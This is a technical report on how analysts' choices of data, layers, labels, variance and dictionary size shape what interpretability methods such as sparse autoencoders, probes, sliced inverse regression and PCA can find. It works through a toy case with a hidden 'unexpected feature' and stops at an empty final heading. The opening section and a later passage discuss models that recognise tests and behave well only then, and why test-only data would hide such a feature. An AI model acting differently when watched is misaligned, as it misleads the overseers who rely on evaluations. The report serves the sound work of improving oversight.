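# How an analyst's prior choice of important directions shapes what interpretability tools can reveal

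## Activations, directions and the analyst's choices

Interpretability is the study of what artificial neural networks learn and how they turn inputs into outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which a training process sets automatically from data. Developers choose the training process, but they do not choose what the network learns from it and often cannot tell what it has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a safety reason for looking inside a network, which is that it may behave well in tests because it has learned to recognise them, and its answers alone would not show this.

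Most interpretability tools break a network's internal activity into parts simple enough for a person to understand. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe two approaches. Reverse engineering splits the activity up first and then asks what each part does. Concept-based interpretability starts with a list of human concepts and searches the network for something that matches each one. The objection to starting from a list is that the analyst will miss whatever nobody thought to include. The reply is that tools without a list also limit what the analyst can find, and nobody has stated those limits.

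### From activations to directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the network holds a list of numbers for that token, called an activation. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) compares ten models, including BERT Large, which has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers in each activation, and Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each. Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, 5,120 numbers specify a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions, where lengths and angles work as they do on paper.

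A direction is a line through the space. Write it as a list *v*, as long as the activation *a* and scaled so that the squares of its entries add up to one. The position of the activation along the line is then the projection

*v·a* = *v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + …

With *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *a* = (2, 1), the projection is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. If a concept has a direction of its own, this number measures how strongly the concept is present. Researchers call the idea that concepts have their own directions the linear representation hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that fits it badly: language models can represent the days of the week as a circle in a plane, so no single line captures them.

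The field has no settled meaning for "feature". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of the word: a single neuron, a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a part of a circuit. This report uses it broadly, to mean anything the network represents, whether or not people have a word for it. An unexpected feature is one that matches no concept on the analyst's list. A deceptive feature is one involved in misleading people, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that it may be hard to distinguish from a feature that only recognises deception in a text.

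Many methods also rely on variance. The variance of a number is its average squared distance from its mean, so it measures how much the number changes from one input to the next. The variance of a direction is the variance of the values obtained by projecting every activation in a data set onto that direction.

A decomposition is a rule that rewrites an activation as a combination of directions,

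*a* = *c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + … + *c*ₖ*v*ₖ + *r*,

where the *c*'s are amounts and *r* is the remainder that the directions fail to rebuild. Methods differ mainly in how they pick the directions. Principal component analysis, which is more than a century old, takes the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most variance still unexplained, and so on. It can never return more directions than the activation has numbers. Many researchers suspect that networks store far more features than that, and that they get away with it because few features are active at once. This is the superposition hypothesis. It led to methods that learn a dictionary, a list of directions often longer than the number of dimensions, and rebuild each activation from a few entries at a time. The sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns such a dictionary,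 is the most common of them.

Both of these methods are unsupervised, meaning they receive only activations. A supervised method also receives a target, usually a label for each input, and looks for directions that preserve or predict it. A probe, for instance, is a small classifier trained to detect one labelled concept from activations.

### Where the analyst's choices enter

An analyst makes at least six decisions to get a readable result from a trained network: which data to run through the network, which layer to read, which labels to supply, what to count as important, how many directions to keep, and what to call them. Unsupervised methods need no labels, but the analyst still has to make the other decisions.

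The choice of data can completely change what part of a network appears to represent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of a language model. The sentences from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events with dates, and those from novels described people pulling objects out of coats and briefcases. An analyst with only the Quora data would have wrongly concluded that the neuron responds specifically to questions about songs. Other neurons also varied with the data, and those in the study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text.

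The choice of data also determines what a learned dictionary contains. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders trained on general text generally had no good entry for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts did. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) attributes such gaps to the dictionary's fixed size, because common patterns take up most of the entries and leave few for fine-grained ones. The paper proposes narrowing the data to one field, such as medicine. This helps within that field, but somebody must again declare what matters, this time by choosing the field.

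Choosing a layer raises a similar difficulty. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) calls the usual selection of a layer for probing "often ad hoc", since many studies use the last layer or try several and report the best. Tikhomirova and Wulff tested how much the choice matters by trying to predict 58 properties of words, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone, from the activations at every layer of their ten models. They corrected for chance fits by subtracting the score that the same procedure produced on shuffled labels. The last layer was not the best for any property in any model. They also varied how they obtained the activations, presenting each word alone, inside a fixed question, or in 50 natural sentences whose activations they averaged. This changed the results about as much as switching models did.

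Labels bring the analyst's expectations into the analysis openly. Examples can be labeled only if somebody has defined a concept well enough to sort them by it, so Sharkey and colleagues conclude that concept probing can find only what its users were already looking for. Some developers of supervised tools say the same of their own work. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents a method for separating the signals that determine which tokens a model attends to, and lists as a limitation that the method "requires knowing what features to look for beforehand".

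The measure of importance is easier to overlook, because it is usually built into the mathematics. Ranking directions by variance can mislead when a network uses two features equally but represents them with unequal variance. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about each input, one easy and one hard. It answered both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the answer, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. The gap narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first, so the order of learning was part of the cause. These were small, artificial tasks, but the same biases appear in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position,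 and more* (2024), the fuller study behind this example, extends the concern to sparse autoencoders. These are trained to rebuild activations with little squared error, and high-variance features contribute most to that error.

The number of directions an analyst keeps determines which features the output can contain. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. When they moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, some improved the reconstruction, which means those entries carried information the smaller dictionary had missed altogether. The researchers found no size at which a dictionary became complete and final, and they call the choice of size subjective.

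An unsupervised method returns numbered directions. *DECODE* (2026) explains that describing them in words is a separate, later step, which can produce unfaithful descriptions. Typical dictionaries have about 16,000 to 262,000 entries, too many to inspect by hand. A direction can also look meaningful even if it was chosen at random. When Bolukbasi and colleagues showed two annotators the top sentences for 33 random directions, both found a pattern in 82% of the sets, compared with 80% for 25 real neurons and 14% for randomly chosen sets of sentences.

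### Declared and implicit priors

Analysts state only some of these decisions. A declared prior is the analyst's explicit statement, before looking, of which concepts, labels or directions matter. An implicit prior is an assumption about the form of features that is built into the method, which an analyst can use without ever stating the assumption. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over what might be true, chosen before seeing the data. A declared prior need not be that exact and may be just a list of words.

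An implicit prior can, however, be a probability distribution in the strict sense. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, worked one out for sparse autoencoders. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many dictionary entries, and this amounts to finding the most probable set of entries under some prior. Because the penalties for separate tokens simply add up, the prior is a product with one factor per token:

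*P*(*z*₁, …, *z*_T) ∝ exp(−λ*R*(*z*₁)) × … × exp(−λ*R*(*z*_T)).

Here *z*ₜ stands for the entries in use at token *t*, *R* is the penalty and λ its weight. A product of this kind implies that what the model represents at one token is independent of what it represents at the next. But in the activations that Lubana and colleagues measured, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance at a given token. Similarly, Hindupur and colleagues found that each type of sparse autoencoder has a built-in assumption about the geometry of concepts, so switching types can expose some concepts and obscure others.

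Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no unsupervised method can identify the independent factors that generated its data without making assumptions. Infinitely many other sets of factors, each a thorough mixture of the true ones, would generate exactly the same data. For example, a round cloud of points looks the same however the axes are turned, so we cannot tell from the points which axes are the right ones. Unsupervised methods can still succeed in practice, because real data may have structure that well-chosen assumptions can exploit. But when the researchers trained more than 12,000 models, they found no way to pick out the good ones without labels.

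This makes the reply to the blinkers worry strong. It also changes the comparison, because supervised tools have implicit priors as well as declared ones. A linear probe for anger has a declared prior that anger matters and an implicit prior that anger is represented along a line.

Other people can read, dispute and test a declared choice, whereas the independence assumption came to light only through a derivation. Such a test can establish that the probe for anger tracks anger, but it can't show whether the network also represents something nobody listed. In their survey, Barez and colleagues compare two kinds of network designed to be readable from the start. They rate the discovery of new features as "not possible" in networks whose designers force the computation through a fixed list of human concepts, although newer variants loosen the restriction. They suggest that methods built for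 discovery may be more useful for safety, where the failures that worry people most may be ones nobody has foreseen.

### Three ways to hide a feature

"Hidden" has several meanings, which call for different remedies. Suppose an analyst studies a model that sorts a company's email and specifies two concepts, complaints and refund requests. The model has also learned to detect when the sender is a journalist, but the analyst does not suspect this.

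A feature is dropped if it is absent from the output. For example, a tool that returns only one score for complaints and one for refunds drops any feature for journalists, and that feature can't be recovered from the two scores.

It is left over if it is in the output but the analyst has neither named nor read it. For example, the tool might return the two named scores and 500 numbered entries, one of which responds to journalists, and the analyst might never open that entry. Real studies leave a great deal unnamed and unread. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the interpreted features, which respond to names, captured a minority of the activations' content. The rest was spread across hundreds of other features that might carry information about the place, the grammar of the sentence or "properties we have not anticipated".

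A feature is merged if the tool folds it into a concept the analyst has named. If the journalists in the data nearly always complain, the complaint score may rise for any journalist, and the analyst will read every rise as a complaint. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines merging formally for sparse autoencoders, where two concepts are merged when they have the same description in terms of the autoencoder's units. The paper also cautions that an autoencoder may hold information about a concept even if no unit is active on all the concept's examples, so the lack of such a unit does not show that the concept was dropped.

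Being left over is the least serious of the three, because the evidence remains and someone may still examine it. Merging is perhaps the most misleading, because the output is labeled and so nobody has a reason to look further.

### A toy case

A small artificial example makes it possible to compare methods exactly. Let an activation have four independent coordinates, each with mean zero.

| Coordinate | Role | Values | Variance | Share of total |
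|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | topic | normal | 9 | 80.0% |
| x₂ | part of the declared concept | normal | 1 | 8.9% |
| x₃ | part of the declared concept | normal | 1 | 8.9% |
| x₄ | unexpected feature | +5 on 0.5% of inputs, −5 on 0.5%, otherwise 0 | 0.25 | 2.2% |

"Normal" refers to the bell curve. The total variance is 11.25. The fourth coordinate is zero on 99 inputs in 100 and has a size of 5 on the rest, so its variance is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. That size is larger than the standard deviation of the topic coordinate, which is 3.

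The analyst declares one concept, *y*, which is 1 when x₂ + x₃² − 1 is positive and 0 otherwise. Raising x₂ always pushes towards *y* = 1, while x₃ counts only through its square, so its sign does not matter. For example, suppose x₂ = 0.5. If x₃ is 0, the sum is −0.5 and *y* is 0. If x₃ is +1.2 or −1.2, the sum is 0.94 and *y* is 1. Neither the topic nor the unexpected feature affects *y*.

Unlike in the toy case, features in real activations do not each have their own coordinate, are seldom independent, and may outnumber the dimensions. Success on the toy case therefore proves little about how a method will do on a language model, but the reason for a failure is easy to trace. Every method receives a large sample of the toy activations, plus the labels *y* if it uses them, and the test is which of the four coordinates it finds.

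## What sufficient dimension reduction keeps and drops for a chosen target

Sufficient dimension reduction is a family of statistical methods that replace many measurements with a few combinations of them, while keeping all the information the measurements carry about one chosen quantity, the target. An analyst can tell exactly what these methods preserve, which is not true of most tools that use a declared target. This makes it easier to see what the analyst gives up by choosing a target.

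The idea goes back to R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics. Cook (2007), in *Fisher Lecture*, quotes a 1922 article in which Fisher wrote that the purpose of reducing data was to "exclude this irrelevant information, and to isolate the whole of the relevant information". Cook points out that applying this idea requires a rule for deciding which information is relevant. Fisher used a statistical model with unknown parameters and counted information as relevant if it helped to estimate them. He left the choice of model to the practical statistician. In sufficient dimension reduction, the target determines which information is relevant, and the analyst has to choose the target.

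### What sufficiency promises

Let *X* be an activation, *Y* the target, and *PX* the projection of the activation onto some set of directions. The projection is sufficient for *Y* if

*Y* ⊥ *X* | *PX*,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Once we know *PX*, the rest of the activation tells us nothing more about *Y*. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding*, give an equivalent form: the distribution of *Y* given the projection is the same as its distribution given the whole activation.

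The whole activation is sufficient for any target, so the useful question is how small a sufficient projection can be. A subspace, such as a line or a plane, consists of a set of directions and all their combinations. The central subspace is the intersection of all sufficient subspaces, provided this intersection is itself sufficient. Glaws, Constantine and Cook (2017) explain in *Inverse regression for ridge recovery* that the central subspace need not exist, but that when it does, it is the unique smallest sufficient subspace. In the toy case, the central subspace for the declared concept *y* is the plane of x₂ and x₃. Adding x₁ would give another sufficient subspace, with one more direction than necessary.

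The definition fixes the plane but not the axes within it. The directions x₂ + x₃ and x₂ − x₃ span the same plane as x₂ and x₃, so either pair is correct. The method can therefore keep a feature and still merge it with others. In the email example, suppose being a journalist helps predict whether a message is a complaint, even after everything else in the message is known. The central subspace for complaints must then include that information, but the analyst may find it mixed into two or three directions that together predict complaints.

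Take a second variable, *Z*, which equals 1 when x₄ is not zero. Sufficiency is defined only in terms of *X* and *Y*, so it doesn't guarantee that the projection keeps any information about *Z*. In this example it keeps none, because the chance that *Z* = 1 stays at 1% whatever the values of x₂ and x₃. The projection has lost the unexpected feature but is still sufficient for *y*. If *Z* and *Y* were correlated, some evidence about *Z* would survive as a side effect of keeping the information about *Y*. An analyst who had chosen *Z* as the target instead would have kept x₄ and lost x₂ and x₃.

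### Sliced inverse regression

The oldest and simplest method for finding the central subspace from data is sliced inverse regression (SIR), which Ker-Chau Li proposed in 1991. Ordinary regression predicts the target from the activations, but SIR reverses this and estimates the average activation for each value of the target. SIR has four steps.

1. Standardise the activations, so that every direction has mean zero and variance one and no two coordinates are correlated.
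2. Sort the inputs by the target and cut them into *H* slices. If the target is a label, each class is a slice.
3. Average the standardised activations within each slice, which gives *H* points *m*₁, …, *m*_H.
4. Form the covariance matrix of those averages, *M* = *p*₁*m*₁*m*₁ᵀ + … + *p*_H*m*_H*m*_Hᵀ, where *p*ₕ is the share of inputs in slice *h*. Its eigenvectors are directions at right angles to one another, and each has an eigenvalue that measures how far the averages spread out along it. Keep those with eigenvalues above zero and undo the scaling of step 1.

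If a direction is unrelated to the target, every slice should have the same average along it, and its eigenvalue should be zero. Standardisation also prevents a direction's high variance from raising its eigenvalue. In the toy case, the topic coordinate x₁ would come first in a principal component analysis, but SIR shrinks it to the same scale as the other coordinates.

SIR can never return more than *H* − 1 directions. After standardisation the overall average is zero, so the slice averages must balance:

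*p*₁*m*₁ + … + *p*_H*m*_H = 0.

Any one slice average follows from the others, so three averages lie in a plane through the origin and two lie on a line. A yes/no label gives two slices and so only one direction, even if the concept involves more. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Classification* (2018) treats this as a defect that directly lowers classification accuracy.

With class labels, SIR finds the same directions, apart from their scaling, as linear discriminant analysis, a classification method that Fisher introduced in 1936. Prendergast and Smith (2019) use this fact in *Influence functions for Linear Discriminant Analysis*. With two groups, the single direction is the difference between the two group averages, corrected for correlations among the measurements.

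### The two conditions

SIR finds the central subspace only if two conditions hold. They guard against opposite errors.

The linearity condition keeps irrelevant directions out of SIR's results. It requires an activation's expected position along any other direction to be a linear function of its position in the central subspace. A fifth coordinate in the toy case, equal to x₃² plus noise, would violate this condition. It would be higher on average when *y* = 1, so SIR would return it, even though x₂ and x₃ already determine *y*.

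The condition holds for any distribution with elliptical contours, including the normal. Ghojogh and colleagues regard it as usually safe because projections of high-dimensional data onto a few directions tend to look normal. Luo and Guo (2023), in *Adjusting inverse regression for predictors with clustered distribution*, are less confident because the theorem behind this view treats the relevant directions as randomly drawn from all possible directions. High-dimensional studies commonly assume instead that only a few of the original measurements matter, in which case the theorem often does not apply.

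The coverage condition requires the directions that SIR recovers to span the whole central subspace. According to Jin and Luo (2024), in *A unified generalization of inverse regression via adaptive column selection*, for this to hold the relevant directions must affect the target asymmetrically, and a target that is a label must also have more possible values than the central subspace has dimensions. The declared concept in the toy case meets neither requirement, because x₃ affects it symmetrically and it has only two values, while its central subspace has two dimensions.

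SIR can miss symmetric effects because it uses only averages. Large positive and large negative values of x₃ both push *y* towards 1, so they cancel in the average. Scrucca (2018), in *Model-based SIR for dimension reduction*, gives an example with a numerical target, *Y* = X₁ + X₂², and four independent normal predictors. Two directions matter and there is no noise, but the average of X₂ is zero at every value of *Y*, so SIR finds only X₁. Glaws and colleagues describe a more extreme case, *y* = x₁x₂. Flipping the sign of both inputs leaves the product unchanged, so every slice average is zero and SIR finds neither direction, although both matter.

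More data does not help with this. In *Simple response and predictor transformations to adjust for symmetric dependency*, Prendergast and Garnham (2014) simulated a target that followed a cosine curve, which is symmetric about zero. They tried to recover its direction by ordinary least squares, which has the same weakness as SIR. The score was the squared correlation between the true and estimated projections, where 1 is perfect. With ten predictors, least squares averaged 0.22 for 50 observations and 0.21 for 500, while the average for principal Hessian directions, a method built on curvature, rose from 0.82 to 0.99. But that method fails on a sine curve, where least squares does very well. Each procedure has a shape of dependence that it cannot detect, so an analyst who uses it implicitly assumes that the concept does not have that shape.

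### Comparing variances as well as averages

Sliced average variance estimation, or SAVE, looks at the spread within each slice. The standardising and slicing are the same as before. The analyst then computes the covariance matrix *V*ₕ of the activations in each slice and compares it with the identity matrix *I*, which is the covariance of the standardised data as a whole:

*S* = *p*₁(*I* − *V*₁)² + … + *p*_H(*I* − *V*_H)².

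The eigenvectors of *S* with eigenvalues above zero are the directions along which some slice is more or less spread out than the full data. Squaring prevents a wide slice from cancelling a narrow one. SAVE also picks up differences in averages, because less variance remains inside the slices when their averages are further apart. It has no *H* − 1 limit, since even two covariance matrices can differ in many directions. However, it further requires the variance around the central subspace to be constant.

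Both conditions hold in the toy case because the coordinates are independent. With a very large sample, about 42.5% of inputs have *y* = 1, and the two methods give the following results in standardised units.

| Coordinate | Average, *y* = 1 | Average, *y* = 0 | Variance, *y* = 1 | Variance, *y* = 0 | SIR eigenvalue | SAVE eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (topic) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
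| x₂ (concept) | 0.65 | −0.48 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| x₃ (concept) | 0 | 0 | 1.83 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.51 |
| x₄ (unexpected) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

SIR finds x₂ only. SAVE finds x₂ and x₃, with x₃ the stronger of the two. Neither finds x₄.

SIR's output lacks both x₃ and x₄, but for different reasons. The coordinate x₃ belongs to the central subspace, and SIR missed it because it compares averages, which don't reveal how the label depends on x₃. A better estimator recovers it. An analyst can detect the mistake without knowing what is missing by checking how well the reduced data predict the label. The best possible rule using x₂ alone gets *y* right on about 77% of inputs, while the full activation allows 100%, so the reduction must have dropped something relevant.

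No such check exists for x₄. It lies outside the central subspace for *y*, so even a perfect estimator with unlimited data would leave it out, and the prediction of *y* would be no worse. x₄ is left out because the analyst chose *y* as the target.

A small sample can obscure this distinction. Among 1,000 toy inputs, only about ten would have a non-zero x₄. Unless those ten happened to divide between the slices in proportion to the slices' sizes, the variance of x₄ would differ between slices. This chance difference alone would give x₄ an average SAVE eigenvalue of roughly 0.1, about as large as the genuine one for x₂. The unexpected feature might then appear in the results by chance, but its eigenvalue would shrink as the sample grew.

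### How much data the methods need

In theory SAVE is the better method, and Jin and Luo recommend that analysts use such methods in place of SIR or beside it. But SAVE has to estimate far more quantities. For an activation of 5,120 numbers, SIR estimates 5,120 averages per slice, while SAVE estimates about 13 million variances and covariances. Glaws and colleagues report that SAVE does worse than SIR when samples are few, and Jin and Luo say that this sensitivity has made SIR almost the only choice for high-dimensional data. They propose using a few well-chosen columns of the SAVE matrix, which can span the same subspace as all of them.

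SIR has a sample-size problem of its own when the central subspace has many dimensions. In *On the Structural Dimension of Sliced Inverse Regression* (Huang, Tian and Lin, 2023), the researchers simulated 15 independent normal predictors, of which the first five determined the target almost without noise. One of their two formulas was

*Y* = X₁ + exp(X₂) + log(|X₃ + 1| + 1) + sin(X₄) + arctan(X₅) + 0.01ε,

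where ε is the noise. They varied the sample from a thousand to 80 million and the number of slices from 2 to 500, and repeated each combination 100 times. For this formula, the lowest average error with 80 million samples was 1.06, against 4.30 for a thousand samples and the same five slices. Multiplying the data by 80,000 had cut the error only to a quarter. At that size, the last two of the five estimated directions could still lie well outside the central subspace.

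The eigenvalues show why, because with 500 slices the largest was around 0.87 and the fifth was around 0.000008. Each slice held 160,000 samples, so chance alone would give the slice averages a variance of about 0.000006, and most of the fifth eigenvalue could be noise. The same experiment also shows the *H* − 1 limit. With two slices, the first eigenvalue was about 0.6 and the second was about 10⁻¹⁷, which is rounding error.

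This example doesn't obviously violate the coverage condition, but the signal for the last direction is tiny. Huang and colleagues prove that, when the formula linking predictors to target is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the weakest signal typically shrinks exponentially as directions are added. The sample needed then grows exponentially. They also observe that most published experiments with these methods stop at four directions. Nobody knows in advance how many directions a concept such as honesty occupies in a language model, so a short list of directions from SIR is weak evidence that the concept is simple.

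Newer estimators do better on some problems. In *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, Xu and Yu (2025) trained a small network and read the directions off its first layer. They gave that layer as many outputs as there were true directions, a number that an analyst would have to estimate in practice. They measured error on a scale where 0 is perfect and, for a single direction, 1.41 means the estimate is at a right angle to the true one. For the symmetric target *y* = x₁⁴ plus noise, with 30 predictors and 300 samples, the average error was 0.90 for SIR, 0.34 for SAVE and 0.12 for the network. On a harder target with three directions and a sudden jump, SIR and SAVE stayed above 1.6 with 1,000 samples, while the network reached 0.08.

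### A repair that looks for clusters

Scrucca solves the symmetry problem by fitting a mixture of normal distributions within each slice and using the average of each component instead of a single average for the slice. A statistical criterion determines the number of components in each slice. If a slice contains one cluster at large positive values and another at large negative values, their averages no longer cancel. The limit on the number of directions also rises, from the number of slices minus one to the total number of components minus one.

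On *Y* = X₁ + X₂², with 400 observations and five slices, the method recovered both directions almost exactly. In another simulation with a purely symmetric curve, its estimate was 4.9 degrees from the true direction, compared with 88 degrees for SIR. The method would probably also find x₃ in the toy case, because inputs with *y* = 1 are about twice as dense near x₃ = ±1.2 as near zero.

The method would probably also find x₄, which is more surprising. Inputs with x₄ at +5 or −5 form small, distant clusters in both slices. A mixture fitted to a large sample would likely give them their own components, whose averages differ along x₄. The method would then return x₄ with a high eigenvalue, although x₄ has no bearing on *y*. This result comes from the part of the method that describes the activations without regard to the label. It is a false positive for someone who wants only what matters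 to the target, but a lucky find for someone worried about unexpected features.

Luo and Guo also use mixtures, but to stay within the central subspace. They assume that the data as a whole fall into clusters and that the linearity condition holds inside each cluster, even if it fails overall, and they correct SIR and SAVE for this structure. Their version can recover relevant directions that ordinary SIR misses, and in simulations it worked even on data without distinct clusters. Since activations from poems, programs and emails may well form clusters, it seems better suited to language models than the original methods. It would still not recover x₄, because the correction is meant to keep the arrangement of the data from being mistaken for a connection with the target.

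### The model's output as the target

Every target so far has been a label or number that someone chose to study one concept. An analyst who fears missing x₄ could instead use the model's entire output as the target, which requires no list of concepts. For a language model, this output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

Some interpretability tools already work towards this target. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) describes lens methods, which translate an activation from the middle of the network into a prediction over the whole output vocabulary. A trained lens has the same kind of aim as an estimator of the central subspace, because it is trained to match the model's output distribution, though lens methods do not estimate that subspace.

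With an output as the target, sufficiency takes on a stronger meaning. Glaws and colleagues studied computer simulations, where the output is a fixed function *f* of the inputs and involves no chance. They prove that a projection is sufficient exactly when the output can be written as

*f*(*X*) = *g*(*PX*)

for some function *g*. Moving an input along a dropped direction then leaves the output as it was. The later layers of a network are also a fixed function of the activations they receive, so the result carries over in principle. A direction that is dropped for a concept label merely adds nothing to the prediction of that label, whereas a direction dropped for the full output is one that the rest of the computation ignores.

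Using the full output as the target also keeps at least as many directions as using any summary of it. Glaws and colleagues cite a theorem that replacing a target *Y* with a function of it, *h*(*Y*), can shrink the central subspace but never enlarge it. For example, a label that records whether the model's next token begins a refusal is a summary of the output, so the central subspace for the output already contains every direction needed to predict that label.

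The theorem does not cover labels that describe the input. Suppose the email model detects journalists but this never affects its output. Dimension reduction would keep that feature if the target were a label for journalists, but drop it if the target were the full output. So neither kind of target is strictly safer, and an analyst with a specific suspicion may learn more by using it to choose the target.

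Keeping more directions also makes the result harder to use. Nearly every direction in a real activation may slightly affect some token's probability, in which case the central subspace is the whole space and the analyst has simplified nothing. To get a short list, someone must decide how small an effect to ignore, which reintroduces a measure of importance. Glaws and colleagues warn that weak but real effects are hard to distinguish from sampling noise. *Slicing-free Inverse Regression in High-dimensional Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2023) notes that most methods assume a target with a single value, and that extending them to many values at once is difficult. Slicing by tens of thousands of token probabilities would leave hardly any inputs in each slice.

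Lenses have similar computational demands. Pettyjohn and colleagues reduce them partly by fitting only selected entries of the vocabulary. One version, which uses the top-ranked entries, cuts peak training memory by up to 70%. By the theorem above, a target restricted in this way keeps the same directions or fewer, and features that affect only improbable tokens are the most likely to be dropped. Another version samples entries so that it stays faithful, on average, to the full output.

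The more serious limit is that the central subspace depends on which inputs the analyst samples. Glaws and colleagues construct a function that equals (*a*ᵀ*x*)² when every input is positive and (*b*ᵀ*x*)² otherwise, where *a* and *b* are two different directions. If the analyst samples only positive inputs, the central subspace is the line along *a*, and the method cannot detect *b*. If the sample covers all inputs, the central subspace is the plane spanned by *a* and *b*.

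Sufficient dimension reduction should drop any feature that never affects the output on the data studied, even when the target is the entire output, although none of these studies tested this on a language model. The dropped feature may still matter on other text. Xu and Yu's result suggests that a network tends to keep what its training target requires, so it would be unlikely to keep a feature that had no effect anywhere. A language model is trained on far more text than any analyst will run through it, and it may have learned the feature from situations that the analyst's data leave out.

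Suppose the toy model gives a false answer whenever x₄ is +5, which happens on one input in 200. The full output now depends on x₄, and a large enough sample will reveal it, but in a sample of 200 inputs there is a 37% chance that +5 never occurs. Selecting inputs deliberately can be worse than sampling them at random. If a model has learned to recognise tests and the analyst collects activations only from tests, the feature that recognises a test has the same value on every input, so no method that looks for differences between inputs can find it in that sample, whatever the target.

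## Principal components, supervised PCA and the weight given to variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) has no target, so it can't discard a feature for being irrelevant to one. An analyst who uses PCA doesn't declare a concept, but does accept the rule that a direction matters more when the data vary more along it. Statisticians have argued about this rule since at least 1957, and several later methods combine variance with a target.

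### How PCA ranks directions

Put the activations in the rows of a table *X* and subtract the average activation from each row. Let *W* hold *r* directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. PCA chooses the *W* that minimises

‖*X* − *XWW*ᵀ‖²,

which is the total squared difference between the activations and the versions rebuilt from the *r* directions. As Ritchie, Balzano and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised PCA*, explain, the same *W* maximises the share of variance explained,

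VE = ‖*XW*‖² / ‖*X*‖².

The two aims coincide because of Pythagoras's theorem. The squared length of each activation is the squared length of the part that *W* keeps plus the squared length of the part it loses, so maximizing the first minimizes the second.

In the toy case, PCA ranks the topic coordinate x₁ first and the unexpected feature x₄ last. The coordinates x₂ and x₃ have equal variances, so PCA finds their plane but does not determine a unique pair of axes within it. An analyst who keeps enough components to explain 95% of the variance will keep three and drop x₄.

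This ranking depends on the units. Christensen (2007), in *Comment*, gives the example of an object whose length is measured in kilometres and whose height and width are measured in millimetres. The first component will give length almost no weight, even if length is useful for prediction. If we multiplied x₄ by ten, its variance would rise from 0.25 to 25 and it would come first. If we instead divided every coordinate by its standard deviation, all four variances would be equal and PCA could not rank them.

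Christensen accepts the original units when all the measurements are alike, such as the dimensions of turtle shells in centimetres. Activations differ from this case, even though they all come from one network, because the next layer multiplies them by learned weights. A direction with a small range can have a large effect if the weights applied to it are large.

Measurements on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, show how much the ranking of components can depend on scale. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the variance of 65,705 activations at each layer. In untrained copies of the network, the first component explained about 4 to 5% of the variance at every layer. In the trained model, it explained more than 90% in layers 3 to 7 and 64% in the last layer. The 64% fell to 6% after the model rescaled each activation, which it does before predicting the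 next token. An analyst who kept enough components to explain 90% of the variance at layer 4 would keep only one.

Variance was also a poor guide to what GPT-2 needs for its predictions. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) projected activations from the middle of the network onto their leading principal components and measured the model's perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty about the next one, so lower is better.

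| Components kept | Variance explained | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

Even the last 0.1% of the variance, spread over 512 directions, accounted for the difference between 145 and 47. In a larger model, Mistral 7B, Salfati compared the 128 leading components with the 128 directions that best predicted the output of the final block, and the two sets overlapped by 4%. Two random sets of 128 directions in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3% on the usual measure, so choosing directions by variance was hardly better than choosing them at random.

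Salfati's explanation is that a direction's importance equals its variance times its sensitivity, where sensitivity is how much the output changes when an activation moves a fixed distance along the direction. But Salfati also found that sensitivity was about the same in all directions of GPT-2. Importance would then be as concentrated as variance, and eight components should have been nearly enough. A more likely explanation is that a few extreme activations account for most of the variance, while ordinary tokens differ mainly in the low-variance directions.

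In recent benchmarks that Barez and colleagues review, PCA did worse than most alternatives, including sparse autoencoders, at detecting concepts and steering a model's output. It sometimes beat sparse autoencoders at finding where a model handles something, but generally did worse than simple supervised methods. Barez and colleagues also object that PCA forces its directions to be at right angles, while real features may overlap.

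### The statisticians' dispute

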